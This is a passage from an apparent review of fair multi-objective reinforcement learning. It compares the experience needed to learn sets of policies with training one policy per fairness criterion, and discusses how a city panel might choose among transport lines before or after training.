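These formulas can also greatly understate the number of runs needed at realistic levels of accuracy. For a moderately long list of possible rewards, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε runs. In the example with 50 states, the second term is 1,000 times the first at ε = 1 and is smaller only when ε is below 0.001. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the second term for M different rewards and reaches SAH³ log(M)/ε².

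### Storing a model and planning later

These exploration methods leave the planner with an estimated model of the environment, which can replace a set of policies. The planner stores the transition probabilities and the groups' rewards, waits for the council to choose a welfare function W, and then calculates one policy. For criteria that apply to average returns, the calculation uses the state-action frequencies x(s, a) from the linear programs described earlier:

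maximise W(v₁, …, vₙ), where vᵢ = Σₛ,ₐ rᵢ(s, a) x(s, a)

The frequencies must satisfy the same linear equations as before. If W is concave, maximising it under these constraints is a convex program, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall, and standard solvers can find it efficiently. The p-means for p up to 1, max-min and the generalised Gini welfare function (GGF) are all concave, so one stored model can be used for all of them.

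*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* solves such programs by repeating two steps. It calculates how much one extra unit of return for each group would raise the score, then uses these amounts as weights to improve the policy, with a penalty on large changes at each step. If the criterion were the sum of logarithms and the current returns were line A's (10, 6, 2), the weights would be 1/10, 1/6 and 1/2, so group 3 would count five times as much as group 1. After k rounds, the remaining loss is at most proportional to 1/k.

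The solution is usually a randomised policy that is fair on average but not in every run. A city that wants fairness within each run can still use the stored model, but its planner has to track accrued rewards as Peng and colleagues do, which takes far more computation. If the city needs a deterministic policy, the planner again has to solve the NP-hard search problem.

A model with 50 states and 5 actions has at most 12,500 transition probabilities, plus 750 average rewards for three groups. It stays this size even if the Pareto front contains millions of policies. But the number of probabilities grows with the square of the number of states, so storing them in a table becomes impractical for large problems.

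Some methods find fair policies after exploring only for weighted sums. Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user specify a convex target set for the average returns, such as at least 5.2 per cent for every group. No single line among the eight meets this target. Their algorithm plans for one set of weights, runs the resulting policy once and shifts the weights towards the groups that fell short. If it picks line F, group 3 falls short and gains weight. The algorithm then picks line E, where group 1 falls short and gains weight. The final policy is a lottery over all the policies tried, and here it would approach a mixture like the earlier one of E and F. The extra runs are few compared with those used for exploration.

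*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does the same for the Tchebycheff function introduced earlier. Exploring once for all weights takes H² times as many rounds as learning for one known set of weights, where H is the number of steps in a run. For runs of 20 steps, that is 400 times as many rounds. With three groups, however, the method for known weights uses four runs per round and the exploration uses one, so the exploration takes only 100 times as many runs.

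### Reusing experience in deep learning

Methods that use neural networks lose these guarantees but can apply the same idea. If the agent stores the whole reward vector after each action, it can reuse that record for any weights chosen later. Envelope Q-learning relies on this, and Siddique and colleagues do the same with Gini weights. The algorithm in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy* also draws new weights for stored steps, and a second version learns a model of the environment. Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) reduce the experience needed in a similar way by relabelling runs.

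Policies can be reused too. A policy's Q-vectors predict its return for each group separately, so the agent can score the policy under new weights without running it again. The GPI-LS algorithm of Alegre and colleagues can therefore choose its next weights without interacting with the environment.

Chouaki and colleagues measured the saving directly. Their shared training, described earlier, took a fifth of the steps of separate training and lost at most about 4 per cent on any of the five criteria. To make sharing possible, they stored the accrued return with every step, so that each learner could calculate its own score.

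Shared training reduces the number of interactions with the environment but not the amount of computation. All five learners update their networks after every step, so shared training makes about as many updates as five separate trainings. Each learner also keeps its own network and its own copy of the experience, although they could all use a single copy of the experience.

Sharing may work less well in longer problems. Each learner decides only a fifth of the actions, because the algorithm picks among the five proposals at random. The fruit tree has only seven steps with two actions each, so the learners often propose the same action by chance. In a problem with 20 moves and eight directions, if the other four learners proposed moves at random, the executed move would match a given learner's proposal only 30 per cent of the time, and all 20 moves would match in fewer than one in a billion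 runs. Giving one learner control of each whole run would avoid this.

Reuse also requires an off-policy learner. Chouaki and colleagues note that policy-based methods such as EUPG and MOCAC can't transfer what they learn to other criteria. A planner who uses such a method must collect new interactions for every criterion.

### Sudden jumps and unfamiliar weights

A single network trained for all weights has to represent policies that may be very different. With equal weights, line A has the highest weighted sum of the eight lines. With weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), line D has the highest, so the network's target jumps from (10, 6, 2) to (3, 8, 6). Networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so near the jump this one may predict a blend that neither line achieves. Training on one side of the jump can also make its predictions worse on the other side.

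*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy* avoids such jumps by replacing the weighted sum with a smoothed Tchebycheff function. Each set of weights then has exactly one best value vector, which changes gradually with the weights as long as no weight gets too close to zero. The proof covers small problems with randomised policies, not neural networks. In tests on eight benchmark tasks, the neural network version had the best average hypervolume rank among recent methods.

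More groups make the weights harder to cover. In steps of 0.1, there are 66 ways to divide the weight among three groups and 92,378 ways to divide it among ten. If the agent draws new weights for each of 500,000 steps, each combination gets an average of about 7,600 steps with three groups but only five with ten. Relabelling helps because the agent can reuse one stored step for many combinations, but the network still has to train on them. So although Wang's result suggests that one dataset may be enough for all weights, the computation needed to use it can still grow quickly.

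Real fronts may be easier to cover than this count suggests. *Hedging on the Frontier* (2026), which studies learning problems in general, gives an upper limit on the number of points needed to cover a front. The limit grows exponentially with the number of objectives, but the actual number can be much smaller.

### Policies that look fairer than they are

A larger set also increases the risk of choosing a policy because of a lucky estimate. Suppose a planner estimates each group's value from 25 runs, and the returns have a standard deviation of 5 across runs. Each estimate then has a standard error of 1. Suppose also that the set contains line C, with true values (5, 5, 5), and 100 policies with the same true values as line E, (2, 7, 7).

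Among these 100 policies, the highest estimate for group 1 is about 4.5, more than twice the true value. Line C tends to look worse than it is, because the lowest of three noisy estimates is usually too low. On average, its worst-off group appears to get only 4.15. A council that applies max-min to these estimates picks one of the 100 unequal policies about two times in three. With 1,000 such policies, the highest estimate for the worst-off group would be about 5.2, more than line C's worst-off group really gets.

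The planner can prevent most such mistakes by using the first estimates only to draw up a shortlist, then testing the shortlisted policies in new runs. With 2,500 new runs per policy, the standard error falls to 0.1, and the copies of line E are easy to recognise. Testing ten policies takes 25,000 runs, which should be counted as part of the experience needed to learn the set. If a transport line is deterministic, one run is enough to test it.

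Values calculated from a stored model contain errors too. Ridel and Cohen sketch why the error for a given policy is at most about √(SAH²/N) after N well-spread exploration runs. In the example with 50 states and 20 steps, a million runs leave an error of up to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 20. Simulating more runs in the same model would not reveal the error, because the simulations would repeat it. The planner has to test the shortlist in the real environment or on data that was not used to build the model.

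### When is a set cheaper than separate training?

Learning a set of policies takes fewer interactions than training a separate policy for each fairness criterion when the number of criteria exceeds a certain ratio. This ratio is the number of interactions needed to learn the set divided by the number needed to train one policy. The table gives it for three groups, 50 states and runs of 20 steps. The first four rows come from theoretical formulas without their constants, and the last comes from an experiment.

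| What the agent prepares for | Source | Cost relative to one criterion | Criteria needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weighted sums, with a simulator | Wang | 2.1 | 3 |
| All weighted sums, from whole runs | Wu and colleagues | 60 | 61 |
| All weighted Tchebycheff functions | Qiu and colleagues | 100 | 101 |
| Any reward function | Jin and colleagues, Ridel and Cohen | 50 | 51 |
| Five criteria known in advance | Chouaki and colleagues | 1 | 2 |

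The figure of 60 is certainly too high. Preparing for any reward function includes preparing for all weighted sums, so the ratio for weighted sums can't be more than 50. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may be too large by a factor of H. Without this factor, the ratio would be 3, close to Wang's. The figure of 100 may also be too high, since it comes from comparing two upper limits that may both be loose.

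With a few groups and an off-policy learner, learning a set of policies probably takes less experience than training a separate policy for each criterion once there are about three to five criteria. This estimate assumes that at least one of these holds: the criteria are weighted sums, the city accepts lotteries over policies, or the planner can list the criteria before training. If the reward itself may change, the number rises to dozens or more.

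The estimate does not apply to the whole front of deterministic policies. If Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation needs all 271 searches in the earlier example with three groups, and each search means training a policy, a council would need to be considering more than 271 criteria before learning the front took less experience than training a policy for each. Separate training also needs less experience when criteria overlap, because one policy can serve several of them. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, two or three policies were nearly enough for all p-means, so a council interested only in p-means would use more experience learning a set that takes as much as five trainings than training those policies separately.

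The break-even point can also depend on what counts as experience. In their single-criterion tests on the fruit tree, Chouaki and colleagues evaluated the policy in 100 runs after every 5,000 training steps. Over 500,000 steps, this adds 70,000 steps, or 14 per cent, that the training budget leaves out. Short training budgets, such as the one for GPI-LS in the transport experiments, can also distort a comparison. A planner should compare methods at equal quality and include the steps used for tuning and evaluation. If simulating a step takes almost no time, the planner should compare computing time instead, and by that measure the shared training of Chouaki and colleagues saves little however many criteria the council has.

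## How does a decision-maker choose, and when is it better to decide before training?

After training, someone still has to pick one policy from the set. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys the tools for this step in fields from engineering design to water management. It reports that a problem with five objectives can produce hundreds of solutions, although most decision-makers want only one. It also finds few systematic studies of who the decision-makers are and what help they need, so many of these tools rest on researchers' assumptions.

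### Setting a minimum for every group

A panel can start by ruling out policies that leave any group below a minimum threshold. According to Osika and colleagues, people have so far brought ethics into these decisions in two ways, by setting such thresholds or by adding fairness objectives.

Suppose a panel agrees that every group must get at least 3 per cent. Of the seven undominated lines, only B (7, 5, 4), C (5, 5, 5) and D (3, 8, 6) meet this floor, and the panel must still choose among them. Moving from B to D takes 4 points from group 1 and gives 3 to group 2 and 2 to group 3. Moving from B to C takes 2 points from group 1 and gives 1 to group 3. If each group had one vote and chose the line that gave it the larger share, D would beat both B and C by two votes to one, although it gives group 1 the least of the three.

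The level of the floor matters as much as the argument that follows. Suppose the panel simply picks the line with the highest total among those that meet the floor:

| Floor | Undominated lines left | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | A (18) |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F | A (18) |
| 3 | B, C, D | D (17) |
| 4 | B, C | B (16) |
| 5 | C | C (15) |

This one rule can select any line in the Lorenz set, depending on a number that may look like a technical detail.

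### Comparing several criteria

A panel that can't agree on a welfare function could apply several and look for a line that does well under all of them.

| Criterion | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 16 | 15 | 17 |
| Geometric mean | 5.19 | 5.00 | 5.24 |
| Harmonic mean | 5.06 | 5.00 | 4.80 |
| Max-min | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| GGF, weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

B is a natural compromise because it comes first or second under every criterion in the table. But C is the safest choice by the worst-case test described earlier, because under each one it reaches at least 88 per cent of the best score, while B falls as low as 80 per cent and D as low as 60 per cent.

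Another weakness of counting criteria like votes is that the result depends on which criteria are on the list. B and D each beat the other under two criteria and tie under the GGF. Adding the p-mean for p = 0.2 would put D ahead, while adding the one for p = −0.5 would put B ahead. The comparison is more reliable for eliminating lines. For example, all five criteria rank D above E, as every criterion of this kind must.

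### Plotting a large set

A table of hundreds of policies is hard to read. A common alternative is the *parallel-coordinate plot*, which has one vertical axis per group and one line per policy. Policy C would appear as a flat line at 5, while policy A's line would fall from 10 to 6 to 2. If all axes use the same scale, unequal policies stand out as steep lines.

Osika and colleagues show such a plot for four reservoirs on the Nile, where Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt have conflicting interests in water and electricity. The plot is cluttered even with only four objectives. Highlighting the best policy for each objective makes it easier to read, but they warn that these extreme policies may not be the most suitable. In the transport example, this would highlight G, D and E, so a viewer could easily overlook B and C.

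Scatter plots that compare two groups at a time avoid some of the clutter, but the number of plots grows from 3 for three groups to 45 for ten. The survey also cites an experiment by Dy and co-workers that found a limit to how many dimensions people can consider at once. Most of the software is for researchers and engineers, and how to support a city council is still largely an open question.

### Policies with similar returns and different behaviour

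Software can shorten the list by grouping similar policies and showing one from each group. Grouping them by returns alone can mislead. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, point out that two water-management policies may have similar expected returns but very different disaster risks. Their method therefore considers behaviour too:

1. It runs each policy 50 times and picks out the five states where the choice of action matters most, which are those with the largest difference between the highest and lowest Q-values.
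2. It measures how much the policies differ in their returns and in these five states.
3. It searches for groupings that work well for returns, for behaviour or for both, and lets the user choose among them.

The researchers tried this on 12 policies for a simulated car on a motorway. All 12 avoided collisions, so the choice was between driving fast and keeping to the right. Grouping the policies by returns gave very different results from grouping them by behaviour, with overlap mostly close to chance. For example, three fast policies had similar returns, but two overtook flexibly while the third kept far behind the car in front. The researchers found this by watching video summaries themselves, so the case study does not test whether the summaries help a decision-maker.

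In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) search automatically for policies with similar returns but very different behaviour. Their method uses a neural network to describe the behaviour in each run with three numbers, averages these over 50 runs per policy, and checks whether policies with similar returns also have similar averages. In a version of Deep Sea Treasure with treasures to the left and right of the submarine, neighbouring policies on the front can travel in opposite directions. Two measures of how well neighbours in returns match neighbours in behaviour were about 0.5 there, compared with almost 1 in a version without this feature.

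The match was much better on two simulated robots, with scores of 0.99 for a front of 80 policies and about 0.95 for one of 160, so returns were usually a good guide to behaviour. Yet in the larger set, one policy lunged forward with abrupt movements while its neighbour stayed upright and moved smoothly. In the smaller set, even the pair the researchers picked out to inspect looked much the same. A high average score can hide a few important differences, and Mone and colleagues stress that only people who know the application can judge whether a difference matters. If option B for a transport line required demolishing homes and option C did not, a table of percentages would not show it.

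There is some evidence that summaries help people understand policies. In a study in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants each saw two kinds of summary and answered 12 questions. They answered better with the kind the paper introduced and rated it slightly more complete, but not clearly better in other respects. The study concerned teams of agents and tested understanding, not the ability to choose well from a front.

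### Learning preferences from comparisons

Most people find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to give each a score. A program can use such answers to search a large set without showing all of it. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, do this in a loop:

1. The user compares two policies.
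2. The program updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how much the user values each policy and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. It picks the policy with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far, which favours policies with high or uncertain estimates.
4. The user compares this policy with earlier ones, and the loop continues until the user is satisfied.

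The program also assumes that more is better on every objective. It adds imaginary comparisons with an ideal policy and a worst one, and it starts from a rough guess that all objectives count equally. In simulations, dropping this guess after a few questions worked better than keeping it.

Few people could name their own value of p, but their choices between actual lines can narrow it down. If a panel member judges by some p-mean and prefers B to D, p must be below about −0.16. If the member also prefers C to B, p must be below about −1.5.

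Zintgraf and colleagues compared three kinds of question: choosing between two options, ranking all options seen so far, and sorting them into a best option, good ones and bad ones. They collected 50 responses from online participants, who looked for the best job offer based on salary, probation time and days of working from home. In one minute, participants answered about 15 questions when choosing between two options, but only 8 to 10 when ranking or sorting. All three formats led to about equally good jobs, but participants liked ranking most and sorting least. Because participants followed a written description of someone else's preferences, the study tests the interface but doesn't show how well people work out their own preferences.

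A second test came closer to a real decision. Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam chose among 75 undominated traffic control settings for one of the city's busiest areas, with 11 objectives for delays and queues.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Format used first | pairs | ranking |
| Pairs: questions and time | 22 in 4:06 minutes | 20 in 2:37 minutes |
| Ranking: questions and time | 8 in 1:43 minutes | 12 in 6:14 minutes |
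| Preferred format | ranking | ranking |

Each expert took longer with the format they used first, so the times are weak evidence of which format is faster. Both experts picked the same setting when ranking but different settings when comparing pairs. This means at least one expert's choice changed with the format or the order of the tests.

More recent work, such as *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025), still relies on pairwise comparisons, and the user studies remain small. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts judged simulated robots for 21 minutes with each of two tools. The tool for comparing groups of behaviours produced more useful feedback, but the experts rated pairwise comparison as easier to use. The sample was too small for statistical significance.

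All these methods model the preferences of one person, and Zintgraf and colleagues leave groups of users to future work. A panel whose members disagree has no single set of preferences to discover. Averaging their answers would be another welfare function, this time over panel members.

### Training for one criterion

Single-policy methods avoid the selection step. Siddique and colleagues (2020) adapted three standard algorithms to the generalised Gini welfare function (GGF). Two of them adjust the policy directly. They estimate how a small change in the policy would affect each group's return, then multiply these effects by the GGF weights, with the largest weight on the group that is currently worst off. If the current policy gives three groups returns of (10, 6, 2) and the weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an extra point for group 3 counts as 0.5 and an extra point for group 1 counts as 0.2.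 The weights are reassigned whenever the groups' ranking by return changes.

They tested the algorithms on species conservation, traffic lights at a four-way junction and a data centre that divides bandwidth among 16 computers. In all three, the adapted algorithms had higher GGF scores than the originals and distributed the benefits more evenly. In the traffic problem, they increased the average waiting time only slightly.

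Training for a single criterion has an advantage in the data centre because a front for 16 parties could be enormous, and Pareto Conditioned Networks already struggled with ten groups in Xi'an. But the criterion's weights halved from each party to the next better-off one, so the worst-off computer counted 32,768 times as much as the best-off. An operator who sees only the finished policy can't tell how much bandwidth milder weights would have saved.

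Fan and colleagues chose a single-policy method for Nash welfare partly because the front may grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Their algorithm tracks what each user has received so far and picks the action with the highest estimated welfare for the whole run. In two simulations, it clearly beat the best policy for fixed weights and the best lottery over policies that each serve one user.

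Fixing the criterion before training does not make the problem easy, however. Fan and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare in every case, even when nothing is random. Their proof considers an agent that receives indivisible items one at a time and gives each to one of several users, who value them differently. Finding a near-optimal policy then means finding a near-optimal division of the items, which is already known to be hard. The difficulty comes from requiring fairness within each run. If only average returns need to be fair, planners can use the convex programs described earlier.

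### Reasons to choose later

The case for waiting is strongest when people don't yet know what they want. Osika and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often form their preferences when they face a choice, and that these preferences depend on context. A council that must name a formula before seeing any lines may therefore pick one it wouldn't defend later.

If preferences depend on context, they also depend on how the options are presented, as the Amsterdam experts' choices suggest. So although choosing after training makes a decision better informed, it may not make it more stable. A panel can guard against unstable choices by repeating the choice with the options in a different format and discussing any change.

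Deciding after training also lets a council see how much of the total it would give up for fairness and what it would get in return. A has the highest total. D's total is 6 per cent lower, B's is 11 per cent lower and C's is 17 per cent lower. With single-policy methods, learning this requires training at least one more policy. Siddique and colleagues could estimate the loss in the traffic problem only because they had also trained the original algorithms.

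The results can also change abruptly with the formula. In the earlier table, raising the floor from 3 to 4 replaces D with B and more than doubles group 1's share. A planner who had trained only for a floor of 3 would not know that such a different line was possible.

### Reasons to decide first

When everyone can see the set, people can also manipulate the choice by proposing a rule that sounds impartial but gives the result they want. A panel chair who secretly wants to help group 1 can propose a floor of 4 followed by the highest total, knowing that this selects B. Someone who favours group 2 can propose a floor of 3 instead, knowing that this selects D. If the panel had fixed the floor before anyone saw the lines, neither could have tailored it so easily.

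One reply is to publish the selection rule before anyone on the panel sees the set. A fixed floor is risky because it may be too low to matter or too high for any line to meet. The rule can instead adapt to the results, such as "among the lines with at least 85 per cent of the highest total, choose the one that gives the worst-off group the most". This rule would select B here. Engineers who have seen early results could still influence such a rule, so the panel should publish it before training starts.

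Under a strict rule, the panel loses part of what it could learn from the set. A compromise is to let the panel depart from the rule if it publishes its reasons. Another safeguard is to hide the groups' names and shuffle the columns. This makes it harder to favour a group, but it also prevents the panel from giving priority to a neglected one.

Training a single policy does not prevent manipulation either, because an engineer can try many sets of weights and report only the policy with the preferred result. Announcing the criterion in advance protects against this, and a city can do that with either approach. The user studies above did not test these arguments, as none examined whether people skew their choices towards a favoured group.

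A more practical objection is that a panel can't discuss hundreds of policies, and a busy panel may accept whichever policy the software displays first. Filters, summaries and small portfolios make the set easier to review, but each relies on assumptions that the panel should know about.

Deciding before training is therefore better if the law already prescribes the criterion, if there are too many parties for the set of policies to be useful, or if an automatic system must run without a panel to consult. It also makes sense if experience is hard to collect and the city is considering only one or two criteria, too few to reach the break-even point estimated earlier. None of these conditions holds in the transport example, which has three groups, simulated runs that are easy to produce, and a council with time to deliberate.

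### Options in between

Some methods collect preferences before training without asking for a formula. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2026) learn the reward of each objective from a teacher's comparisons, which reflect overall welfare, and then train one fair policy. They tested the method with simulated teachers, some short-sighted or inconsistent, so it is unclear how well it works with people.

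Another option is to train one policy for the highest total and steer it towards fairness once it is in use. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* does this with a second network that estimates how much each action would contribute to welfare, given what each party has received so far. The method then raises the probabilities of actions with high estimates and leaves the original policy unchanged. The paper reports substantially higher welfare with little loss of performance.

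This saves retraining the main policy, but an operator must be able to read its action probabilities and observe each party's reward during use. The second network also needs training on recorded runs. Because the method multiplies existing probabilities, it can't introduce an action that the original policy never takes. For example, if that policy always builds line A, steering can't make it build line C.

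A city that has learned a whole set of policies can also revise its choice later. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) proposes moving step by step along the front towards the user's new preferences. This needs no further learning, and users may find gradual changes less disruptive. But the results of Mone and colleagues show that a small change in returns can bring a large change in behaviour, so even a single step may still be disruptive. The approach is better suited to services that a city can adjust, such as bus timetables, than to a metro line.

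### Choices that come before both

Whoever defines the rewards influences what counts as fair, whether the city chooses its fairness criterion before or after training. Mone and colleagues describe a submarine whose designers did not know that part of the map was off limits. The front does not show that some policies cross this zone, because no objective measures it. In a transport problem, a reward based on recorded trips would likewise leave out trips that people don't make because they have no transport.

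The definition of the groups matters just as much, because each division makes different inequalities visible. Suppose the planners in the three-group city merge groups 2 and 3, which have equal travel demand. The shares then become:

| Line | Group 1 | Groups 2 and 3 together |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 7 |
| E | 2 | 7 |
| F | 11 | 2.5 |
| G | 12 | 1 |

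D now dominates E, so even a full Pareto front leaves out E, the best line for the old group 3. A now passes the floor of 3 per cent, so the rule of choosing the highest total above that floor selects A instead of D. Under A, the people in the old group 3 would get 2 per cent, but the panel would see only the average of 4 per cent.
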